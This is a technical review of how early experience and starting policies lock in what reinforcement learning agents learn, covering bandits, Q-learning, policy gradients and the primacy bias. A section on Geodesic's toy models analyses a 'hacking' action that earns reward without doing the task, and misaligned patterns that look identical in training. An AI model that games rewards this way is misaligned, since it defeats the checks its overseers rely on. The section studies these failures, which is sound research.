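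The agent then switches to whichever path starts with the higher estimate. An agent that has always gone left estimates L1 at 0 and R1 at −1, so it keeps going left. An agent that has always gone right estimates R1 at 2 and L1 at −1, so it keeps going right. The dividing line is ρ = 1/4. Both agents have the same reward function and perfectly accurate estimates for the states they visit, but the left-going agent earns 0 on every run and the right-going agent earns 2.

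A little exploration doesn't help. If the agent that prefers left acts at random 5 per cent of the time, it goes right on 2.5 per cent of its runs and learns that R1 is worth 2. But its visits to L2 are 39 times as frequent, so the estimate the two states share comes out at about −0.93. It would have to act at random more than half the time to change its preference. The agent visits every state infinitely often, as Watkins and Dayan require, but it still prefers left because it has no table with a separate entry for each state.

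In this example the starting policy decides the outcome only through the first batch of data, so the order of early experience could have the same effect. If programmers chose the agent's first ten runs and then let it act for itself, it would end up going left for good if two of those runs went right, but going right if three did.

Young and Sutton also moved the rewards around within each path without changing the totals, which gave quite different results.

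| Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, +1, −1 | 0, +3, −1 | Settles on either path, depending on its starting policy |
| 0, −1, +1 | 0, −1, +3 | Switches between the paths for ever |
| 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +3 | Always settles on the left |

In the last row, every agent ends up on the left whatever its history, so the result is the worst for the designers but involves no path dependence. The middle row has no fixed point, meaning no set of estimates that the method would leave unchanged. According to Young and Sutton, De Farias and Van Roy showed in 2000 that a related method, approximate value iteration, can also lack one. A policy that changes smoothly with the estimates always has at least one fixed point, but it may have several.

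These results come from a method that evaluates each policy fully before changing it. Young and Sutton also ran Q-learning and two actor-critic algorithms, which update gradually, 30 times each on every version of the task. On the version in the top row, the runs of each algorithm settled in two different places, though some runs of one actor-critic seemed to settle in neither.

### The same data in opposite orders

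Order can also matter when the data stay the same. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified a problem they call delusional bias. A Q-learning update assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. With function approximation, there may be no weights that make the agent take all the actions its updates assumed.

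Their example is a chain of four states in which the agent can go on or stop. Going on from state 4 earns 2. Stopping in state 1 earns 0.3 and gives a 10 per cent chance of a jump to state 4. Nothing else earns a reward. The agent has two weights, w and u, and its estimates are:

| State | Going on | Stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8w | u |
| 2 | 0.8w | 0 |
| 3 | −w | 0 |
| 4 | −w | u |

The best plan would be to go on every time and earn 2. But the agent goes on from state 2 only if w is positive, and from state 3 only if w is negative, so it can never do both. The best it can do is stop in state 1 and go on from state 4 whenever it gets there, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

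Suppose the agent learns from a batch of data about each state in turn, fitting each batch fully before the next. Lu and colleagues describe a case in which the batches run from state 4 back to state 1. Fitting the data from state 4 sets w to −2, so going on there has a value of 2. State 3 leads to state 4, so its data don't change w. State 2 leads to state 3, which now has a value of 2, so fitting its data requires 0.8w = 2, which changes w to 2.5. The agent then also values going on from state 1 at 2. When it acts on these estimates, it goes on as far as state 3, where going on now has a value of −2.5, so it stops there and receives nothing.

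Running the batches in the opposite order, from state 1 to state 4, produces a different agent. The data from state 4 come last and leave w at −2 and u at 0, so the agent stops in state 1, continues from state 4 and earns 0.5, the most it can. Both agents have had the same data and reward function. Repeating the batches in the same order reproduces each result, so the difference lasts as long as the schedules differ.

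The order effect in the chain would probably disappear under ordinary online training, a common schedule in which the agent learns as it explores. Lu and colleagues found that Q-learning trained this way settles on a compromise that earns 0.3. The order effect also favours recent experience, since the last batch to change w determines what the agent does.

### Better features and larger networks

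The problem can persist even when the features can represent the optimal values exactly. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) tested such a case by running a linear version of a widely used deep Q-learning algorithm three times on a task with two states and two actions. Every run began from the same weights with a nearly optimal policy. One run ended with the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy, and one kept switching between two worse policies. More data would not have helped the unsuccessful runs, because the worse outcomes were stable. Gopalan and Thoppe found no stable worse outcomes when they applied the same analysis to values stored in a table.

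Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning can have two solutions even when the features are ideal in this sense. In their simulation, nine of ten runs converged to one solution and the tenth approached the other. All ten started from the same weights, so only random differences in experience could have led them to different solutions. These experiments show path dependence in general, not the effect of order alone, because the content of the experience differed between runs as well as its order.

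Some restrictions restore the single limit. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses approximators that compute each estimate as a weighted average of others. Averaging can't widen the gap between two sets of estimates, so the contraction still holds. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo and Meyn found conditions under which linear Q-learning converges if the agent gathers its data with a fixed policy. Gopalan and Thoppe say such results require a policy that is already close to optimal, which limits their use for an agent that hasn't learned one yet.

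For neural networks, the evidence is mixed. *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, a deep Q-learning agent's estimates approach the optimal values to within a bounded error. Lu and colleagues argue that any network of fixed size has some combination of choices it can't represent, so a larger network doesn't remove delusional bias in principle, though it may be large enough for a given task. When Young and Sutton trained small neural networks on versions of their left-or-right task, networks with four hidden units learned to perform well on all of them. With only two hidden units, many of the 30 runs on the version with two fixed points first approached the worse policy, but every run eventually escaped to the better one. Young and Sutton could not tell whether deep Q-learning generally escapes the worse policy or whether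 this was a quirk of their set-up.

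## How early choices limit what an agent learns later

An agent that underrates an action may stop trying it and so never receive the rewards that would correct its estimate. In Young and Sutton's left-or-right task, the agent got stuck partly because different states shared an estimate, but an agent can also get stuck when it keeps a separate, correctly calculated average for each option.

The simplest examples are multi-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and receives a reward. The agent has no states to keep track of.

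### A greedy agent with two options

Option A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so it pays 0.6 on average. Option B always pays 0.5. The agent tries each option once and from then on picks the one with the higher average payoff so far, choosing A if they tie. Researchers call such an agent greedy.

B's average is always 0.5, so the agent stays with A until A's failures outnumber its successes. A's average is then below 0.5, and the agent switches to B. B always pays exactly what the agent expects, so the agent never tries A again.

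The number of successes minus the number of failures is a random walk, which starts at 0, goes up by 1 with probability 0.6 and goes down by 1 with probability 0.4. Let h be the probability that the walk ever gets one step below its starting point. It may do so straight away. Otherwise it goes up first, and then has to fall two steps, each with probability h. So

h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3 (0.4/0.6). The walk drifts upwards, so it has some chance of never falling below its start, which rules out 1. Two thirds of agents therefore end up permanently on the worse option, and nearly half leave A within three tries. An agent that leaves after one failure values A at 0, while one that stays will eventually value it at about 0.6, even though both have the same reward function.

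The order of A's outcomes can determine which of these happens. Suppose A's first five outcomes are fixed in advance as three successes and two failures. If the failures come last, the agent tries A all five times and still prefers it. If a failure comes first, the agent tries A once and leaves. Five of the ten possible orders make the agent leave before it has seen all five outcomes. The average of all five is 0.6 in any order, so order matters here only because it determines how many outcomes the agent sees.

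Trying A more often at the start slowly reduces the agent's risk of ending up on B. If the agent tries A ten times before it becomes greedy, that risk is 41 per cent. After a hundred tries, it is about 3.5 per cent. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews proofs that greedy agents can fail in this way with substantial probability even after many initial samples, and that such tasks typically carry some chance of permanent failure.

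A proof in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows that an agent stays trapped only if the early data mislead it about the other options and the option it settles on keeps giving about the reward it expects. The paper calls such an option a decoy. B is a perfect decoy because its reward never falls below what the agent expects.

Greedy agents do better when they have many options. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020), under certain assumptions the total reward that a greedy method loses over T steps grows only slightly faster than √T, provided there are more than √T options. With that many, at least one nearly best option will probably give good enough early results that the agent keeps choosing it. But different agents may settle on different options, so agents that lose little reward may still learn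 different values.

Continued exploration removes the trap. Suppose the agent chooses at random on 10 per cent of steps, so that it tries A on at least 5 per cent. After A's failures first outnumber its successes, the agent needs an average of five more tries of A to bring the record back to even, which takes about 100 steps. It may leave A again, but A's average approaches 0.6 in the long run, so the agent eventually prefers A for good. It still tries B on 5 per cent of steps, which lowers its average reward by 0.005 per step. Exploration works much better here than in Young and Sutton's task because only experience with A changes the estimate of A.

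### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and economists call this kind of trap the hot stove effect. Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never again jump on any stove, even a cold one.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) used the effect to explain why people and organisations often seem to dislike risk and change. Learners repeat what has worked, which biases them against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones. The greedy agent above only compares averages, so it has no dislike of risk, but it usually ends up with the option that gives the same reward every time.

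An agent may never discover that it underrates an option, but it will discover that it overrates one, because it keeps trying that option. If A paid with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would be worse than B, and its failures would be certain to outnumber its successes eventually, so no agent would stay with A forever by mistake.

A milder version of the effect occurs when a learner uses an option less without giving it up. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise it draws only one more. The mean of learners' final averages is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up below 0. After a first average of 1, ten more draws bring the expected average down to 1/6, but after a first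 average of −1, one more draw raises it only to −2/3. This bias is a temporary form of path dependence, which disappears as the draws accumulate and becomes permanent only if the learner stops drawing.

Taking sample size into account does not entirely prevent the problem. Denrell also studied learners that do this by updating their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Their beliefs were correct on average, but if they sampled more after good results, most of them still underestimated the option in his bell-curve case. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias because the learner doesn't drop an option as quickly after bad luck, but it also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

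### When the best policy stops learning

A greedy agent ignores how trying an option now could help it choose better later. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild asked whether a learner that fully takes this into account is certain to find the best option. His learner was a seller that chose from a limited set of prices without knowing how likely customers were to buy at each one. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi's *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), he found that even a seller with an optimal policy may never learn the truth about demand. The firm may settle on the "wrong" price and never learn from its mistakes, according to the American Economic Association's *Michael Rothschild, Distinguished Fellow 2005*.

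Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the opportunity cost of experimentation. A variation on the two-option task shows how it works. The agent knows that A pays 1 with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.2, and it gives the better case a probability of q. B still pays 0.5, and the discount rate γ is 0.9. A single try of A costs the agent

0.5 − (0.2 + 0.4q) = 0.3 − 0.4q

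compared with choosing B. At best, the try would reveal the truth. If A turned out to be good, the agent would gain 0.1 on every later step, which is worth 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9 today. The try therefore can't be worthwhile unless 0.9q is greater than 0.3 − 0.4q, which requires q to be above about 0.23.

Suppose an agent starts with q, its probability that A is the better option, at 0.5. After seeing A fail twice, it lowers q to 0.2 and should never try A again. But even if A is the better option, it will fail twice in a row 16 per cent of the time. Unlike a greedy agent, which gets stuck because it plans badly, this agent gets stuck even though it makes the best possible use of what it knows.

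A more patient agent would persist longer. With γ at 0.99, the threshold for q falls from 0.23 to about 0.03. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, a 2019 survey, notes that Rothschild's result depends on discounting, since Kelly proved in 1981 that a related optimal rule without discounting leads to complete learning. The discount rate is set in the learning algorithm, not the reward function, so someone who read only the reward code could not tell how easily the agent would give up.

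Learning can also stop while an agent keeps gathering data. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, a seller knows that the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so the seller learns nothing from whether a customer buys at that price. If the seller gives the second formula a probability of 2/3, then a price of 1 maximises its expected revenue from the next customer. It therefore keeps charging 1 and never learns which formula is true, although the best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and about 1.33 under the second. Harrison and colleagues proved that a seller that always stays clear of uninformative prices quickly learns which formula is true.

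The learning algorithms of the seller and the two-option agent never stop running, so continued learning alone can't ensure that early effects fade as Byrnes expects. An agent must also keep getting experience that tests its early estimates. None of these agents avoids such experience on purpose, but a more capable agent might.

### Equally rewarded actions

Many agents learn a policy directly instead of comparing value estimates. In policy-gradient methods, the agent has an adjustable number θ for each action, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

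p₁ = exp(θ₁)/Z, where Z = exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂) + exp(θ₃) + …

The training program changes the θs in whichever direction raises the average reward fastest. If action i earns rᵢ, the average reward J is the sum of all the pᵢrᵢ. A small increase in θ₁ raises p₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate p₁pⱼ. Its total effect on J is

p₁r₁ − p₁(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) = p₁(r₁ − J)

With exact gradients and very small steps, θ₁ changes at the rate p₁(r₁ − J). If an action is better than average, its parameter rises, and it rises faster if the agent already chooses that action often.

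Now suppose that actions 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward, r*, and at least one other action earns less. Subtracting their rates of change gives

d(θ₁ − θ₂)/dt = (p₁ − p₂)(r* − J)

J stays below r* as long as the agent sometimes chooses a worse action. If action 1 starts out more likely than action 2, the right-hand side is positive, so θ₁ − θ₂ increases, and so does the ratio p₁/p₂ = exp(θ₁ − θ₂). The reward gives action 1 no advantage, so it gains only because it started out more likely.

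A growing ratio could still level off, at 3 to 1 for example. To see why it doesn't, consider exp(−θ₁). Its rate of change is

−exp(−θ₁) × p₁(r* − J) = −(r* − J)/Z

because exp(−θ₁) × p₁ is just 1/Z. This no longer depends on θ₁, and exp(−θ₂) changes at exactly the same rate. The difference between them, c = exp(−θ₂) − exp(−θ₁), is therefore constant. This makes the ratio of the probabilities

p₁/p₂ = exp(−θ₂)/exp(−θ₁) = 1 + c/exp(−θ₁)

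If θ₁ rises without limit, exp(−θ₁) approaches 0 and the ratio goes to infinity. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) discovered the constant difference and proved that the probabilities of all the worse actions approach 0, but they left open how equally good actions would share the remaining probability. The same equations show that the agent ends up choosing action 1, which starts ahead, every time. The rates of change of the θs add up to zero, so their sum never changes. The θs of the worse actions must fall without limit relative to θ₁, and the sum can stay constant only if θ₁ itself rises without limit.

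In this example, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and time is scaled so that each θ changes at exactly the rate given above.

| Time | Action 1 (reward 1) | Action 2 (reward 1) | Action 3 (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| About 15 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| About 1,100 | 95% | 5% | 0.05% |

Action 2 gains probability at first because it is much better than action 3, and only later loses probability to action 1. That second stage is very slow because it depends on the difference between r* and J, which is nearly zero by then. In a training run of limited length, the less likely of two equally good actions could keep a substantial share of the probability.

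### Toy models of faithful and hacking behaviour

In 2026 the research group Geodesic used these equations to explore how a language model's habits before reinforcement learning might affect what it learns from reward. Each of its toy models has three options. In the first model, two options earn the same reward and the third earns less. With exact gradients, whichever of the two high-reward options started out more likely came to dominate.

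Real training programs estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts. Geodesic simulated a common method called RLOO, which compares each attempt in a group with the others. In a group of four attempts, for example, an agent might choose action 1 three times for a reward of 1 and action 3 once for a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.75, so the update raises θ₁ and lowers θ₃. It doesn't change θ₂, although action 2 would have earned the same reward as action 1. Action 1 is now more likely to appear in the next group, where the update can raise θ₁ again.

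Geodesic started its runs with the two high-reward actions equally likely. Exact gradients would have kept them equal, but the sampled runs finished with very different mixtures, depending on which actions happened to come up early. Larger groups and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs. When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, RLOO makes no update, so a mixture of equally good actions hardly changes once the agent has stopped failing. This is a form of lock-in, because further training on the same reward doesn't restore the balance.

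The same mathematics applies to motives. Geodesic replaced the actions with three patterns of thinking, each with its own fixed behaviour. One usually failed at the task. The other two, aligned and misaligned, performed identically in training but differed in situations outside the training distribution. Runs that began with different proportions of these two looked the same throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new situations. Byrnes's two value functions for lying would also be tied in training, and in this model the one that was stronger at the start would come to dominate.

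Geodesic also considered a case without a tie. A faithful action, which attempts the task properly, earns 0.8 on average because the agent can solve only 80 per cent of the problems. A hacking action, which gets the reward without doing the task, always earns 1. If both start out equally likely, the agent comes to favour hacking. If hacking starts out rare enough, the agent comes to favour the faithful action first, because an action's gain depends on how often the agent chooses it.

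With exact gradients, the faithful action's lead is temporary. Once the agent behaves faithfully almost every time, J is about 0.8. The faithful action is then no better than average, while hacking is still better by 0.2, so its probability keeps rising. If x is the probability of hacking and the agent no longer fails in any other way, then

dx/dt = 0.4x²(1 − x)²

On the table's time scale, hacking takes about 270 units to reach 50 per cent if it starts at 1 per cent, and about 2,500 if it starts at 0.1 per cent. A lower starting rate makes the faithful behaviour last longer but does not change where training ends, which depends on the reward. When two actions are equally rewarded, the starting point decides the outcome.

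The distinction matters less if the rewards are nearly equal. If hacking earned only 0.001 more than the faithful action, the rise from 1 to 50 per cent would take 200 times as long, or about 54,000 units. Training would probably end long before that, so the result would look the same as with an exact tie.

Sampling makes a favourable start less reliable. In some of Geodesic's sampled runs, the agent learned to hack from starting points where training with exact gradients for the same number of steps left it still favouring the faithful action. In those sampled runs, the agent happened to try hacking early, and the updates then made hacking more common.

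### Committing to a worse action

Training with exact gradients always reaches the highest reward in these models, but training with sampled updates may not. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave an agent two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and found that it could end up choosing the worse one forever.

Chung and colleagues' result depends on the baseline, a number that the training program subtracts from each reward before updating the policy. A positive difference makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 counts as +1, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat anything it tries. They call this committal behaviour. The baseline does not change the average update, so an analysis based only on exact gradients would miss the problem.

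Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when the policy is close to certain. An agent that starts at even odds has a 50 per cent chance of picking the worse action first. With a step size of 0.5, if the agent keeps picking that action, the first update raises its probability to 73 per cent, the second to 84 per cent and the third to 91 per cent. The probabilities rise so quickly that their product stays well above zero, leaving a chance of about 24 per cent that the agent never tries the better action. In the researchers' simulations, with 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 per cent of runs converged to the worse action, with higher rates at larger step sizes.

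A constant step size helps a table-based value learner forget its early experience, but it can have the opposite effect on an agent that samples from its own policy, because large steps can make the agent stop choosing an action before it has tried that action enough. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) proved in *When Can the Two-Armed Bandit Algorithm Be Trusted?* that an older learning rule can similarly settle on the wrong option if its steps stay constant or shrink too slowly.

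Several changes keep the agent from committing permanently to the worse action. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better action in this two-action task, because its steps shrink as the policy approaches certainty. It can still choose the worse action almost every time for a long period before it converges. Natural gradients also converge if the agent collects data with a separate policy that keeps trying every action, and the training program corrects for the difference between the two policies. The separate policy's probability of choosing each action can shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t.

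A higher baseline helps too. In a task with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, a baseline between 0.7 and 1 makes the agent less likely to repeat the second-best action and more likely to repeat the best one. Chung and colleagues proved that such a baseline always leads to the best action in this task, whereas the baseline that minimises random variation in the updates can lead to the second-best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for fixed rewards, using the policy's true value as the baseline ensures convergence to the best policy. Actor-critic agents use a learned estimate of that value, so permanent commitment may be less common in practice than in the example with a baseline of −1. But a critic that starts too pessimistic acts as a low baseline until it improves, and the agent may commit to an action during that time.

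Chung and colleagues found similar behaviour in a task with more than one step. An agent started in one of four connected rooms. The two neighbouring rooms held goals with rewards of 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest held a goal with a reward of 1. The agent kept its behaviour varied for longer and tended to earn more reward when the baseline was higher. With the lowest baseline, it settled on a policy that reached none of the goals in the time allowed.

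### What the toy models leave out

Geodesic presents its models as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave the same way. The toy agents have one task and three fixed options, with a separate θ for each. A neural network usually trains on many tasks, and an update on one can strengthen or weaken a habit on another. Two motives that tie on one task may earn slightly different rewards on the next, which would break the tie. A network can also develop behaviours during training that it never showed at the start, and the toy models leave this out. Researchers have begun to test the same dynamics in language models.

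The models also optimise reward alone, while many training programs add a second term to the objective, commonly an entropy bonus that rewards the agent for varying its choices. With a bonus of strength β, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/β). Equally rewarded actions therefore end up equally likely whatever their starting probabilities, which removes the path dependence found in the exact-gradient model. Chung and colleagues note that the bonus also stops the agent from fully converging to a policy that maximises reward alone.

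Another common choice, especially for language models, is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(rᵢ/β)

Two equally rewarded actions keep their initial probability ratio. The penalty can also make the initial probabilities matter more than a difference in reward. When β is 0.1 and hacking earns 0.2 more reward than the faithful action, training multiplies the odds of hacking over acting faithfully by e², or about 7.4. An agent that starts out 99 times as likely to act faithfully as to hack ends up about 13 times as likely, so it still acts faithfully about 93 per cent of the time, however long training continues.

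## The primacy bias: overfitting to early experience

A greedy agent with two options gets stuck because it stops collecting the experience that would correct it. An agent with a neural network can get stuck even when it already has that experience in its replay buffer. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) described one such failure in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning, and took the name from psychology, where it refers to the strong influence of first impressions on people.

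A network overfits when it matches its training examples so closely that its predictions for other cases get worse. The risk is greatest at the start of training, when the agent has few examples and most of them come from nearly random behaviour. Nikishin and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which an overfitted agent acts badly, collects poor data and learns even less.

### Heavy priming

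The first experiment in "The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested an extreme case of overfitting to early experience. The researchers used the SAC algorithm to train a simulated four-legged robot to run, normally with one learning update for each step of new experience. A second agent had the same algorithm and settings, but after its first 100 steps it made 100,000 updates on those steps alone before returning to ordinary training. It still had not recovered after almost a million more steps.

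The unprimed agent learned the task, so the task was not too hard for the algorithm or the network. The primed agent may have failed because it could not learn from its later experience. But it chose its own actions, so the problem may instead have been that this experience contained too little about running for any agent to learn from.

Heavy priming also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the primed agent made 100,000 extra updates and from then on collected different experience. To isolate that effect, experimenters would have to give another agent the same extra updates on the same 100 steps halfway through its training.

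### A new agent with a failed agent's data

In the second experiment, on the same running task, Nikishin and colleagues raised the replay ratio, the number of learning updates per step of new experience, from 1 to 9, and the agent performed poorly. To test whether the data was at fault, they gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights as its initial experience and trained it at the same ratio. The new agent's returns rose quickly and came close to the best possible.

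The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it. The new agent learned at a ratio of 9 when it began with a full buffer, so that ratio isn't too high in itself. The main remaining difference between the two agents is that the failed agent's network had already trained on a small buffer.

The new agent also collected its own experience, so it could correct its mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive agents trained only on another agent's play and generally failed to learn from it.

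The experiment doesn't show that the earliest experiences caused the damage. The failed agent made nine updates per step throughout its training, and updates at any stage might have harmed the network. To find out when the harm occurred, experimenters could save copies of the failing network at different points in training, give each copy the same full buffer, and see which copies can still learn from it.

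### Resetting the network

Nikishin and colleagues proposed a simple remedy, which works as follows:

1. Train the agent as usual for a fixed number of steps.
2. Replace the weights in the last layers of its networks with new random ones.
3. Keep the replay buffer and go straight back to ordinary training.
4. Repeat at regular intervals, typically 3 to 10 times in a run.

After a reset, the agent trains its new weights on a large buffer that mixes early and late experience, whereas it began training the original weights on only a few steps of experience. It usually returns to its previous performance within a few thousand steps.

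They tested resets on three algorithms. SPR learned Atari games from a small amount of play, and they reset only the last of its network's five layers. SAC learned control tasks from exact measurements, such as joint angles, and they reset its networks completely. DrQ learned control tasks from images, and they reset the last three of its seven layers.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets |
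|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | 569 | 762 |

These scores are interquartile means, averages that leave out the top and bottom quarters of results. On the Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. The highest possible score on the control tasks is 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence intervals with and without resets overlap for SAC, but not for the other two algorithms.

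The benefit varied between tasks. Resets raised SPR's average score in 18 of the 26 games and lowered it in the other eight. In Up N Down, the score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200, but in Pong it fell from 2.1 to −9.0. On cheetah-run, in which a simulated animal learns to run, SAC consistently succeeded without resets even at 32 updates per step. Resets gave no major benefit there and caused brief drops in performance.

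Nikishin and colleagues ran further tests that helped narrow down why resets help. When they emptied the buffer at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch every time. When they restored the network's original random weights instead of drawing new ones, resets worked almost as well, so unlucky starting weights were not the problem.

Nikishin and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting. SAC scored 501 with neither, 412 with a penalty on large weights, and 219 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In the heavy priming experiment, they tried 11 strengths of the weight penalty, and none helped the agent recover. They conclude that resets suit this kind of overfitting better. Another possible explanation is that ordinary overfitting is only part of the problem.

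### The role of the replay ratio

The effect of resets on SAC depended heavily on how many updates it made per step:

| Updates per step | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

SAC scored 501 without resets and 656 with them, each at its best settings. At the ordinary ratio of 1, resets lowered the score. The bias therefore mattered mainly when programmers tried to get more learning out of each step of experience. They often want to do this because collecting experience can be slow or expensive.

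Resets also helped more when the value targets were noisier. To compute a target, an agent can add up several real rewards before it relies on a value estimate, and longer sums vary more by chance. SPR gained up to 40 per cent from resets when it summed 20 rewards and nothing when it summed three. Nikishin and colleagues had predicted this pattern because noisy targets are easier to overfit.

Ordinary replay gives early experience more practice than late experience. Suppose the training program draws β samples from the buffer for every new step. When the buffer holds s steps, each of them gets β/s draws on average. A step that arrives at time t in a run of N steps therefore gets a total of about

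β(1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N) ≈ β ln(N/t)

With 10 updates per step and 256 samples per update, β is 2,560. In a run of a million steps, the 1,000th step is drawn about 17,700 times and the 500,000th about 1,800 times.

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*, proved a version of this result and argued that resets alone can't remove the bias. When they trained SAC with seven resets at a replay ratio of 10, its errors on the newest experience still rose as training went on. They then sampled old steps less often and added new layers to the critic during training. Final scores on two tasks were 53 and 27 per cent higher than with resets alone.

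These gains came from both changes together, so they don't show how much early experience contributed. The imbalance in draws also needn't do lasting harm. In a table-based learner with a constant step size, the effects of old updates would gradually fade, however many there had been, and after a reset, the new weights have not been trained on anything. If the imbalance harms a network, something about the network must make the effects of early updates hard to undo.

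### Exploding value estimates

Nikishin and colleagues noticed that failing agents often had badly wrong value estimates. In one task, DrQ had to swing up a pole and received a reward only when it succeeded. It reached the goal in about 2 per cent of attempts, but its critic's estimates collapsed and it made no progress. In another task, the estimates grew far too large and had not returned to normal even after hundreds of thousands of steps. DrQ with resets learned nearly optimal policies on both tasks.

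Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, argue that exploding value estimates are a major cause of the bias. They repeated the heavy-priming experiment on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. Each agent took 1,000 random steps, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on that data. Agents with more priming generally took longer to start learning, but they could still learn.

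The primed agents' value estimates were far too high even for the experience in their buffers. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no true value can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. Overfitting alone should instead produce accurate values for the experience in the buffer and poor values elsewhere.

Hussing and colleagues think the trouble starts with actions the agent has never tried. The critic learns from the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the actor would now take in the next state. The buffer may contain no example of that action, so no data corrects the critic's estimate of its value. The estimates share weights, so raising the estimate for a recorded action can also raise the estimate for an untried one, which raises the next target.

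Suppose every reward is 0.5, and the critic always rates the untried next action 20 per cent higher than the recorded one. Each full round of training then gives

Q ← 0.5 + 0.99 × 1.2Q

The estimate starts at 1 and passes 110 within 20 rounds, although the true value can't exceed 50. A primed agent can't correct the overestimate by trying the overrated action, because it makes all its priming updates before it can act again. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the optimiser makes it worse, because it carries some momentum from past updates into new ones.

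They tested this explanation by adding a penalty that kept the actor's choices close to the recorded actions during priming. The estimates grew much less but still became too large.

In a second test, Hussing and colleagues changed the critic's features, the list of numbers that represents each situation and action just before the final layer. They divided each list by its length as a vector, so that (3, 4) and (300, 400) both become (0.6, 0.8). Only the final layer then sets the scale of the estimates, so the earlier layers can no longer inflate them. With this change, the estimates stayed reasonable through 100,000 priming updates, and the agent began to learn as soon as priming ended.

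The normalised agent had the same opportunity to memorise its early data, so this is strong evidence that exploding values caused much of the damage on this task. It doesn't completely rule out overfitting, because normalisation may also affect how a network overfits.

In ordinary training on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step, value estimates exploded at arbitrary times, not only at the beginning. Hussing and colleagues suggest that the cause, at any stage of training, is poor coverage of possible situations and actions. If so, early experience would be dangerous mainly because there is so little of it.

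Exploding values explained only part of the problem. Across 15 control tasks, normalised agents did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8, and adding resets improved their scores. On a hopping task, SAC with resets did better than a normalised agent, possibly because resets counteracted value estimates that were too low. But on especially difficult tasks with a simulated dog, agents with only resets did no better than random behaviour, while normalised agents learned well.

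The two priming experiments had different results on recovery, but they used different tasks and different amounts of early data. Hussing and colleagues also saw some primed agents' estimates drop suddenly from very high to very low. After the drop, the networks could represent fewer differences between situations. Some of these agents recovered and others got stuck. Hussing and colleagues suggest this may be why Nikishin and colleagues' primed agent never recovered.

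In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) directly measured the problem with untried actions. They trained an agent to make the simulated dog walk and held out 5 per cent of its experience from training. The critic's errors were larger on this held-out experience than on the training data, as overfitting would predict. The errors were larger still when the researchers reset the simulator to the held-out situations and let the agent take the action it now preferred.

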